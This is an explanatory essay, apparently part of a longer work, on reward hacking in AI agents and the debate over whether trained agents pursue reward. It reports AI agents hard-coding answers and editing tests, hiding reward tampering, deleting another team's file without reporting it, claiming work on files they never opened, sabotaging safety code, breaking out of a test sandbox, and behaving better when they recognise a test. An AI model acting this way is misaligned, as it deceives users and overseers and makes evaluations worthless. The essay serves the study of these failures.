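Hidden tests may also add little to a careful reading of the code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment that made it easy to hard-code answers or edit the test files. An AI judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases of such cheating, and hidden tests improved detection only minimally.

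Loopholes matter most when the task is hard. Suppose an agent cheats in 5% of its attempts and always passes the tests when it does, while its honest attempts pass 20% of the time. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.24. The push towards cheating is its frequency times the gap between its reward and the average, or 0.05 × (1 − 0.24) = 0.038. The push on honest work, calculated the same way, is −0.038. If honest attempts always passed, both pushes would be zero.

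### How often agents cheat

In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and 30.4% on another. In the second set, the model could often see the code that scored it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results METR got when it changed the instructions. The cheating rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat" and 70% with "Please do not reward hack". When METR asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended, the rate was 95%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but none of the requests came close to stopping the cheating.

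Cheating is often hard to tell from an honest bug. Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* (2025) by altering the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the instructions. In the leap-year task, for example, a test might require 2023 to be a leap year. A program that follows the instructions must then fail, so the pass rate measures cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version built from real software problems.

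These altered tests serve the same purpose as the moved coin in CoinRun. Following the instructions and passing the tests normally lead to the same code, but *ImpossibleBench* makes them require different code. An agent that passes is aiming to pass the tests. It may have inferred that the tests were a better guide than the instructions to what the user wanted, so the prompt needs to state which takes priority.

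Cheating rates depend heavily on the tasks. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. The models took these shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of cases, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest and DeepSeek-R1-Zero the highest. Rogero notes that models which behave well on the standard tasks may cheat on harder versions, as we would expect from the arithmetic above.

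The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar rates in cybersecurity tests where an agent has to find a hidden string of characters. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor that reviewed the agents' reasoning and actions may have missed some cases. It also cautions that cheating in this sense doesn't imply a human-like intention to deceive.

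Cheating can still produce good code. Rogero describes how the software company Cursor audited 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a software-engineering benchmark. An AI auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A user who only wants the bug fixed might not mind, but the score no longer measures whether the agent can fix bugs that nobody has fixed before.

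A habit of hard-coding answers would explain only some of this behaviour, because agents also change their methods when they are blocked. When developers at Qwen, the Chinese AI group, blocked some of the commands that agents were using to fetch material from the code-sharing site GitHub, the agents tried others. In one of the institute's tests, which was impossible to solve because of a configuration error, the model kept trying and went as far as running code on an outside service.

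The most serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. The agents' behaviour shows the kind of recovery from interference that Flint's definition of an optimising system requires. It is strong evidence that they were steering towards passing the test, though researchers dispute whether that amounts to wanting reward.

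### The lower rates of late 2026

In early December 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Gray Swan tests AI systems for safety, and its tracker measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker with others from Faisal.

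| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

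The four models with downloadable weights scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

Small differences near the top of the table mean little. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the models near the top and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be chance.

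Gray Swan uses the same scenarios for every model, so an easier evaluation can't explain the improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, but better tests during training could. If a developer closes the loopholes in its training tasks, cheating stops earning reward, and the next model is less likely to learn to cheat. Gray Swan's scores can't distinguish this from a change in what the model aims at. The distinction matters to a buyer because a model that had never encountered a loophole that earned reward could learn to exploit one in later training.

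Some cheating may also have become harder to detect. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, argues that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and builds known loopholes into tasks so that a program can detect their use. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes nearly dismissing an AI grader's reports of cheating by Fable 5.2 as false alarms, because the model's explanations were so convincing. On closer inspection, the explanations gave numbers that differed from those in the code.

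The same post has the most direct evidence that models behave better when they recognise a test. peralice used a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, then added a sentence to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With the added sentence, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

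peralice calls this work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. The added sentence could also have acted as a hint about what the user wanted, much like an instruction to behave well. Even without it, Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 did. That could be a real improvement, or the newer model may have recognised the test without being told.

Anthropic's own audits suggest that such recognition is common. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, internal signs that the model saw the situation as a test appeared to shape its choices in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

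The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat less in Gray Swan's scenarios, and some of that improvement probably carries over to ordinary work, though nobody has shown how much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

Less dramatic problems are still common in other tests. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or documents (*Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, 2026). In two-thirds of runs the agent left some files unopened, and in about four-fifths of those runs, or roughly half of all runs, it didn't tell the user. Agents that overclaimed missed planted defects almost twice as often as those that opened every file.

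*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. The rate was 94% when the teammate's work had been accepted and 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected it. On a new problem with no teammates' work to look at, the rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record. A low cheating rate among agents working separately may therefore be a poor guide to how often the same model cheats in a team.

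### What rewarding exploits does to other behaviour

Vaid's agents picked up cheating from their context, without further training. Training that rewards cheating can have wider effects. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to exploit coding tests, then trained it with RL on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its models, choosing tasks that had loopholes.

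The model learned the exploits. Its scores rose on all six of the researchers' measures of misaligned behaviour at about the point when the exploits began to succeed in more than 2% of attempts. It became more likely to deceive people and to disrupt monitoring. In one test, it was given work on code for AI safety research and tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. None of the training tasks had rewarded sabotage. In a comparison run on the same tasks, the researchers discouraged exploits and did not see the same rise.

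They then tried to fix this with ordinary RLHF, which removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. A developer who checked only the conversations would have thought the problem was solved.

A technique called *inoculation prompting* worked better. The researchers changed the RL training prompt to tell the model that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still exploited them almost every time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.

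The Alice and Bob experiment suggests why permission might help. Suppose a model acts as a rule-follower 90% of the time and as a rule-breaker 10% of the time, and only exploits earn a reward. If the prompt forbids exploits, the rule-breaker earns 1 and the rule-follower earns 0. The average is 0.1, so the push towards rule-breaking is 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09. If the prompt permits exploits, both characters use them and earn 1. The push is then zero, so training no longer favours the character that would also sabotage code.

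This is a simplified version of one explanation. Rogero writes that researchers poorly understand why inoculation prompting works, and cites evidence that misbehaviour may persist but appear only in certain contexts. The way permission is given also matters. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites a study by Jose and Stastny in which training documents described reward hacking as acceptable, but the model still became more widely misaligned once it learned to hack.

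Khursheed and colleagues tested whether a model with firmly established values would resist learning to cheat. They taught OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b a written constitution whose rules included being honest, avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They used documents, example answers and RL with an AI judge that rewarded answers consistent with the constitution. Then they trained the model on coding tasks that rewarded exploits.

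The original model, which wasn't trained on the constitution, went from cheating on 3% of one set of *ImpossibleBench* tasks to 38%. The models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following it didn't reduce the cheating. They cheated less than the original on very different tasks, such as writing a thank-you note graded by counting grateful phrases, but AI monitors caught a smaller share of their coding exploits than of the original's.

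A second experiment rewarded the models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. By the end, the models trained on a constitution complied about as often as the original model. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they reasoned that the rules didn't apply, while the original model did so before 34% of its own. One argued that a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". Training on the rules seems to have taught these models to explain away violations more than to avoid them.

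The experiments used one fairly small model, so they can't show how a much larger one with more thorough training would behave. But they do support MacDiarmid and colleagues' point that loopholes in training can do more damage than making test scores inaccurate. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* provides further evidence, reporting that fine-tuning models on low-harm exploits made them more willing to use exploits that required serious harm and evading oversight.

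### Exact checkers

Some checkers are far harder to exploit. Lean is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Each step of a Lean proof must follow from fixed logical rules, and a small program called the kernel verifies every step. If the kernel is sound, it accepts a proof only when the stated theorem follows from the axioms and definitions.

In the leap-year example, a developer could require a proof that the function's answer matches the rule for every year, instead of testing four years. This would rule out both the list of four answers and the program that checks only divisibility by 4, because neither can be proved correct. But for ordinary software, somebody first has to write down exactly what the program should do, which is often much harder than writing tests.

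In mathematics, the statement to be proved often exists before anyone starts work. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a Lean version of the proof followed the next day. A mathematician can be sure of the result without trusting the model or even understanding its reasoning, as long as the formal statement is the right one.

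Program search can use an exact evaluator in a similar way. In 2023 Google DeepMind applied its FunSearch system to the cap set problem. The goal is to choose as many points as possible from a grid three points wide in every dimension, with no three on a line, where lines can wrap around the edges. A language model wrote programs for choosing the points, an evaluator ran them, and the system put the best programs into later prompts as examples to improve on.

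In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, 16 more than the previous record. The evaluator can check the whole set by confirming, for each of its 130,816 pairs of points, that the third point on their line is not in the set. FunSearch as a whole searches for large cap sets, but the language model inside it might not search at all, because the surrounding program compares the candidates.

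Loopholes appear again when the evaluator is only approximate. In 2025 Bogdan Georgiev, Terence Tao and two colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system, sometimes exploited evaluators that checked a condition only at sample points. For example, in a search for functions that are never negative, an evaluator that tried only whole numbers could accept (x − 0.5)² − 0.1, which is positive at every whole number but equals −0.1 at x = 0.5.

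### What a proof checker leaves out

Even a perfect kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose someone writes the formal version with "or" in place of "and", so that it becomes the claim that there are infinitely many numbers n such that n or n + 2 is prime. This follows from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the twin prime conjecture would remain unproved.

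Rewarding a model for accepted proofs does not discourage such a mistake, and may encourage it if the wrong statement is easier to prove. People therefore still have to read the statement and its definitions. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, which may be thousands of lines long.

The kernel also accepts a valid proof whether it is elegant or unreadable. Mathematicians often value a proof for ideas they can use elsewhere, and those ideas may be hard to extract from a long machine-written file. A true theorem may also not interest anyone. To reward clarity or importance, a developer would have to return to ratings, or to AI judges like those that did poorly in the TASTE experiment.

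In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Differences in how these tasks are rewarded would help explain it. More training against a proof checker produces more correct proofs, but a model trained long enough against an essay judge writes essays that exploit the judge's mistakes.

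Reward quality is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since open-ended work may also require knowledge of particular people and organisations that no training set contains. Progress is also easier to measure where a program can count the successes. In coding, a test suite can confirm in seconds that a change fixes a bug, but the team may need to work with the code for a year to find out whether the change was a good one.

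## The dispute over whether reward is the goal of a trained agent

An agent that hard-codes the answers to its tests earns the reward without doing the work, which can make it look as though the agent wants reward. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued against the idea that RL is bound to make an agent want reward because it strengthens whatever earns reward. People still argue about the essay, partly because they read its title in different ways.

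### Turner's argument

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Suppose a trainer teaches a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a reward button each time it succeeds. A robot that optimises for reward would press the button itself when it got the chance, and leave the rubbish on the floor. The definition concerns what the agent steers towards, and doesn't require it to represent reward internally or search for ways of getting it.

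The argument starts from the role of reward in training, where it multiplies an update to the network. If the robot sees a can, grabs it and drops it in the bin, the update strengthens the computations that led it to do so. Turner first wrote that reward always reinforces the computations that came before it. This isn't true of every RL method, so he later corrected it to say that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

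The robot can go through all of this without representing reward. While it picks up the can, its network has to keep track of the can and the bin, but not of the reward, which is a number in the training computer. Turner compares reward to the colour of the room. If the walls are blue every time the robot earns a reward, we don't expect it to learn to seek blue walls, because the colour played no part in its decisions. In 2022 he thought the same was true of reward.

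The robot might later work out what the button does, and could then predict that pressing it would make the robot more inclined to press it again. But training has made the robot pursue clean floors, and it wouldn't clean any if it kept pressing the button. Turner therefore expects a sufficiently thoughtful robot to leave the button alone, much as people often avoid an addictive drug when they know what it would do to their other aims.

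One reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with the reward, as training in CoinRun did for reaching the right-hand end of the level. Evolution also selected people for passing on their genes, but that didn't become their main aim. So training an agent with reward doesn't imply that it maximises reward.

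### Three claims under one title

In a follow-up, *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner (2025) separates three claims that readers of the essay had treated as one.

Part of the dispute is about definition. An agent doesn't count as a reward maximiser just because RL produced it. The CoinRun agent, which was trained with RL but ran past the coin, is enough to show this.

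Another argument is that, in realistic settings, reward functions don't represent goals. A goal ranks outcomes as better or worse, whereas a reward determines how the training program changes the network. Developers often give a robot a few points for moving towards an object because this helps it learn to pick the object up, but they don't want it to value the movement for its own sake.

This claim is less certain because some reward functions do express what the designers want, such as a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing. One of Hubinger's co-authors on *Risks from Learned Optimization* also thought the disagreement was largely about words. Researchers can call the reward an objective, meaning the objective of the training process, and still understand that it affects the agent only through updates.

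The remaining claim is a prediction that, in practice, RL won't produce systems whose main aim is the reward signal. It could be false even if the other two are true, and most of the serious disagreement is about it.

### Agents that learn to pursue reward

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods. These adjust a policy directly from its scores, without a built-in model of the environment to plan with. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that this limit leaves out the systems that matter, because people and language models can plan. Language models have also learned from huge amounts of text written by people who plan.

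Restricting the training method also doesn't restrict what the trained network can do. Gwern's example uses two levers, only one of which is worth pulling. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever, and keeps pulling it if someone swaps the levers after training. A recurrent network instead trains on levers that sometimes swap, and receives a record of its past rewards. Once trained, it switches levers after about five failures, even though its parameters stay fixed.

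Some invented numbers show why it might wait that long. Suppose the better lever pays out 80% of the time and the worse one 20%, and the chance that a swap has just happened is 1 in 1,000. A failure is four times as likely if the levers have changed places. After five failures in a row:

odds of a swap = 4⁵ ÷ 999 = 1,024 ÷ 999

The odds now slightly favour the other lever, so it makes sense to try it. A policy-gradient method has produced a network that acts as if it were estimating which lever gives reward and choosing accordingly.

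This is good evidence that a simple training method can produce a reward-seeking agent. Reward-seeking was worth learning because the recurrent network could see its payouts and the swaps meant that a fixed habit stopped working. A language model doesn't normally see its reward, although a coding agent can often run tests much like the ones that will determine it.

Gwern and Turner also disagree about AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that combines a network with a search through possible moves. Gwern treats the network as a store of shortcuts for the search. With enough time, the search would reach the end of every possible game, and the actual results would correct any mistakes in the network's estimates. Go programs of this kind give up territory when they are ahead to make victory safer, because their reward depends on winning, not the margin.

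Turner accepts that a program optimises for reward if most of its strength comes from searching directly over reward. He denies that this describes AlphaZero, whose search relies on the network's learned estimates of how good a position is. Changing the rule that decides who has won, without retraining the network, would help to settle this. Near the end of a game the search can reach final positions, so the program should quickly follow the new rule. In the opening it would still depend on estimates learned under the old rule. Turner therefore seems to be right about the opening, and the opposing view about the end of the game.

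### The pressure from imperfect graders

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, objected more generally that a system that understands the world well will tend to score better by choosing whatever it expects to earn reward than by trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should therefore favour reward-seeking over time.

Suppose that in 5% of tasks the grader is wrong, so that doing the task properly earns 0 and giving the grader what it checks for earns 1. In the other 95%, both approaches earn 1. A model tries to do the task in 99% of its attempts and works out what the grader will reward in the remaining 1%. Its average reward is 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.9505, and the push towards working out what the grader rewards is:

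0.01 × (1 − 0.9505) ≈ 0.0005

The push is small, but it stays in the same direction for as long as the grader makes such mistakes. It would be zero if the grader were perfect or if the model never thought about what the grader rewards. Turner's original argument relied on the second possibility.

Christiano doubted that this would protect an agent for long. GPT-3 began as random numbers, yet gradient descent turned it into a network that seems to deal with the meanings of words, not only with which words occur together. Turner replied that a network solving mazes has to distinguish exits from walls to earn its reward, so training will build that ability, but the network doesn't have to represent the reward itself. This reply works best when the grader is accurate. When the grader makes mistakes, predicting its verdict helps the network earn reward, just as recognising an exit does.

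Turner also suggested that a clever agent could avoid experiences that would change its goals. An agent that pursues raspberries might stay out of a maze containing a blueberry worth 100 times as much reward, because it could foresee that finding the blueberry would train it to pursue blueberries instead. A critic objected that an agent able to predict how training would change it should also be able to predict the reward, and would get the blueberry. The objection holds only if the agent already chooses by predicted reward, which is the point in dispute.

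### Whether researchers had made the mistake

Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at DeepMind and OpenAI, thought Turner had overstated a sound point. Drawing partly on Christiano's reply, he objected that fewer researchers had made the mistake than Turner supposed. He also argued that improving the reward function is still one of the best ways to influence an agent's motives, even though the function doesn't define them. Turner answered that nobody knows which rewards lead to which motives, so it is hard to tell what counts as an improvement.

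Hubinger and colleagues had made a closely related point in 2019 when they distinguished the training objective from the mesa-objective. That same year, Eric Drexler had written that rewards in some RL systems are "signals that guide training" and not sources of value to the agent.

In a follow-up, Turner maintains that prominent people, including the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Yoshua Bengio, did infer from the definition of RL that it produces reward-maximising agents. One reader thought Bengio might have meant only that training looks for a policy with high reward, which is true. The two claims are easy to confuse because "the RL agent" in "the RL agent maximises reward" can mean either the training algorithm or the policy it produces.

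Another respondent to the essay said that reward is at least what the researchers who design RL methods optimise for. They try many methods and keep those whose agents score well, while also caring about cost and how many tasks a method can handle. The respondent guessed, without testing it, that Dreamer, a powerful general-purpose RL method, would produce a maze agent closer to a true reward maximiser than the agents Langosco and colleagues trained. If so, Turner's prediction could gradually become less reliable as researchers find better methods.

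### Wanting reward and gaming a specification

By 2025, coding agents were often cheating on their tests, and people asked Turner whether this had refuted his view. He blames much of the confusion on the term "reward hacking", which Dario Amodei and colleagues used in 2016 for both specification gaming and a different behaviour, trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the stored score with the largest possible number.

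When the leap-year program passes its tests by listing the four answers, the grader still calculates the score as its designer intended, and only the program is bad. Turner thinks nearly all the cheating people have observed is like this, and that his essay was never about it.

Gaming a specification and reasoning about reward can occur separately. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of a model with a fixed habit of skipping difficult tests, which games the specification without reasoning about reward. A model that does reason about what earns reward can behave well if it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

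Some cases are hard to classify as either reward tampering or specification gaming. One reader of Turner's follow-up mentioned a model that was told to make a program run faster and altered the timer instead. This is reward tampering if the timer is part of the reward function, and specification gaming if the timer only supplies information to the function, as a camera might. Another reader preferred to call it specification gaming but accepted that there would be borderline cases.

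Readers also questioned whether the distinction matters in practice. A deployed model usually has no reward signal to overwrite, so the two kinds of agent might behave alike. But developers may start training models continuously while people use them, which would create such a signal. The distinction also matters for security, because developers who expect a model to tamper with the signal need to secure the computer that stores it as well as write better tests.

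One reader took a position between the two, suggesting that models like o3 want to "solve the task", where "the task" is closer to what earns reward than to what the user meant. Such a model might tamper with test code without caring about the reward value recorded on the training computer. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly warns that focusing on AI systems that care specifically about reward means missing related motives that are at least about as plausible. This is consistent with Turner's own point that selecting for reward also selects for whatever comes with it.

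### The argument Turner withdrew

Turner did give up one of his arguments. In 2022 he reasoned that an agent's main goals form early in RL, before it knows what reward is. Training can't strengthen thoughts about reward that the agent doesn't yet have, he argued, so other goals would be in place by the time it learned about reward, just as people come to care about their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system.

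This may be true of a robot that starts with no prior training, but language models begin RL after pretraining on a lot of text about rewards, graders and AI systems that try to maximise their scores. So in the calculation above, the model's starting tendency to work out what the grader rewards is unlikely to be zero, and RL can increase it.

Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. One reason is that a model trained on text saying that clever AI systems always chase reward may come to see itself as such a system and chase reward too. Another is that he thinks it would be fairly easy to deliberately make a language model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to. He still predicts that models won't start doing so spontaneously in ordinary training.

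### The 2024 tampering experiment

Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, as evidence for his prediction. They trained language models on a series of tasks that could be exploited, beginning with easy exploits such as flattery. They then gave the models a task that the earlier training had not covered, in which the models could alter their own reward.

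Denison and colleagues report that a model trained on the whole series altered its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 1 in 730), and in 7 of those it also took steps to hide the change. A model without this training never altered its reward in 100,000 trials. Turner's follow-up gives a lower count of 8 in 33,000 (about 1 in 4,100).

Either figure is hard to reconcile with an agent that reliably takes available reward. An agent that did so 70% of the time would have altered its reward in about 23,000 of the trials. Learning to exploit several tasks therefore had not given this model a general drive to control its reward.

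The low rate of tampering is weaker evidence about whether reward was the model's goal. A model with that goal could still miss the opportunity, fail to work out what the change would do, or avoid it because other training had taught it not to tamper with files. It could also pursue reward only by producing outputs that the grader scores highly. Turner acknowledges that the experiment covers only tampering, and that there was no experimental data on models that choose actions because those actions maximise reward but don't tamper with the reward signal.

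At the paper's rate, a million opportunities to tamper would produce nearly 1,400 cases. The comparison with the untrained model suggests that training on easier exploits caused the tampering, since at the same rate the untrained model would have tampered about 137 times in its 100,000 trials. The experiment therefore supports Turner's prediction about what models mainly pursue, but also gives some support to critics who expect exploits to generalise. The model dates from 2024 and had far less RL than current ones.

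### What a model means by "reward"

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and some mention reward in it. Turner argues that even a sentence like "To get higher reward, I should do X" has at least four possible explanations.

The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, as a student might talk about getting marks. It may be repeating a pattern from pretraining, where AI systems in stories and articles often talk about reward. It may want reward as a means to something else, such as keeping developers from changing it. Or it may value reward for its own sake, which is the only one of these four possibilities that Turner's essay argued against.

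These explanations predict different behaviour. If the model is speaking loosely, it should stop doing X once it learns that the grader has a fault and that X ruins the work. If it is repeating a pattern, deleting the sentence from its reasoning might not change what it does next. A model that wants reward in order to avoid changes to itself should stop pursuing it once a developer convinces it that the score won't affect its training, while one that values reward for its own sake should continue.

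The last two are hard to separate while training continues, since a high score serves both. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking in either case if its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A model can act on such beliefs without writing them down, so one that never mentions them may still be reward-seeking.

### A forecast with a test

Turner has turned his prediction into a forecast that evidence could refute. He would be wrong if a credible published result showed an RL-trained system that met all of these conditions:

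- Given a clear choice, it picks a higher reward signal without completing the task over completing the task without a higher signal, more than 70% of the time and across varied situations.
- This behaviour came from standard RL, and not from instructions to maximise reward or from training on examples of doing so.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing stored values or deceiving the process that assigns rewards.

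A second forecast is about whether such a system would still appear if researchers could show that RL was responsible and the model wasn't imitating a stereotype of AI, for example by training it on text that contains nothing about AI.

The first condition fits the definition in Turner's 2022 essay well, because it separates reward from the task, just as moving the coin separated it from the wall. The third condition makes the forecast much harder to refute. A model that always gave graders what they wanted, at the expense of the task, would not count against the forecast unless it also deceived them or interfered with the reward signal, though many people would still say it optimised for reward.

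The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 looked for ways to deceive a scorer, which comes close to the third condition. But that was a single incident, and nobody had given them a clear choice between a higher score and a completed task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports more systematic experiments on o3. A late checkpoint broke a promise 87% of the time when researchers had taught it that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they had taught it that the grader rewarded honesty. This behaviour doesn't meet Turner's test, because the model broke its promise to finish the task and didn't interfere with the reward signal. The difference does suggest that beliefs about a grader can strongly affect what a model does, even if the model would never touch the button.

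## OpenAI's o3 during training: whether the model aims at its grader

If a grader rewards correct code, a model that aims for the grader's reward and a model that aims to do what its developers intend will both write correct code. More training of the same kind can't separate them, because both earn full reward. In CoinRun, researchers solved this problem by moving the coin. With a language model, the equivalent is to change what the model believes its grader rewards.

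Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to do this. They mainly studied four checkpoints from an o3 training run meant only to improve capabilities. The run included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

These checkpoints were good candidates because they sometimes reasoned openly about graders. In one test, the user asked for an odd number, but a block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. A late checkpoint identified the conflict and did not follow the user's request. In tests designed to reveal this tendency, an early and a late checkpoint wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took the action the grader would reward in 39% to 42%. At least some of those actions therefore came without written reasoning about graders.

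### Why the belief is trained in

The simplest experiment would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt. One problem is that the model would probably not believe it, because the researchers needed to instil false and rather silly beliefs, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular kind of quotation mark.

A capable model may also recognise the prompt as a test. When the researchers tried this approach, one model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Another treated the stated grader preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. Both would have appeared to ignore graders' preferences, although at least the first was trying to satisfy a grader.

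Højmark and colleagues instead used *synthetic document fine-tuning*. They had a language model write about 4,600 documents for each belief, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers that all treated the belief as fact. In one, a transcript of a company meeting, OpenAI's chief executive calls double quotation marks a commitment. They then trained the model they were studying to predict this text, with the same loss as in pretraining. The documents describe only what somebody rewards or prefers, never how AI models respond, so that the model could not learn the response by copying it.

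Their early experiments, which gave the model a belief about only one party, didn't work. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law required list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python code. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law and started writing list comprehensions. A model that learns what its grader likes could similarly infer that users like it too, and adopt it for the users' sake. In describing the method, OpenAI also raises the possibility that reading thousands of documents about list comprehensions simply brings them to mind.

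The solution was to teach the model about two parties who disagree. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions and that users prefer for-loops, which build a list one item at a time. A second copy learns the reverse. Then:

gap = rate of list comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the users prefer them

If the first copy uses list comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both the grader and the users would have a gap of zero, even if it strongly favoured list comprehensions, because both copies would favour them equally. A negative gap would mean that the model followed the users rather than the grader.

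For most comparisons, the researchers convert each rate p to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), before subtracting. A rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move, and log-odds allow for this. A rise from 90% to 99% is an increase of 2.4 in log-odds, while a rise from 50% to 59% is an increase of 0.36.

### Testing the method on models with known aims

Nobody knows in advance which party o3 tries to please, so testing the method on o3 can't show whether it works. Højmark and colleagues therefore made three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please one party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they placed the model in a workspace full of conflicting preferences and told it to act for that party. They kept the runs in which it complied, removed the instruction, had the model rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing that party had been its own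 aim, and trained it on the results.

On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three versions. The version that served the grader favoured it over users by 81 points. On three other sets of coding tasks, the method still identified the right party for the versions serving the grader and the leadership, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

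Højmark and colleagues blame that version of the model, not the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the training to please users had worked least well in this version. This version did shift towards users compared with the original. Their explanation is reasonable, but they offered it after seeing the result. The method therefore seems better for detecting changes between versions of a model than for determining whether a single model serves its grader.

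A more independent check used two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had trained them with RL on coding tasks, and they had learned to pass by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues gave the models short Python tasks and measured how much more often their choice between list comprehensions and for-loops followed the grader's preference than an opposing party's. They averaged this gap over three opposing parties. The table compares the models before and after they learned to cheat.

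| Model | Average gap before | Average gap after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

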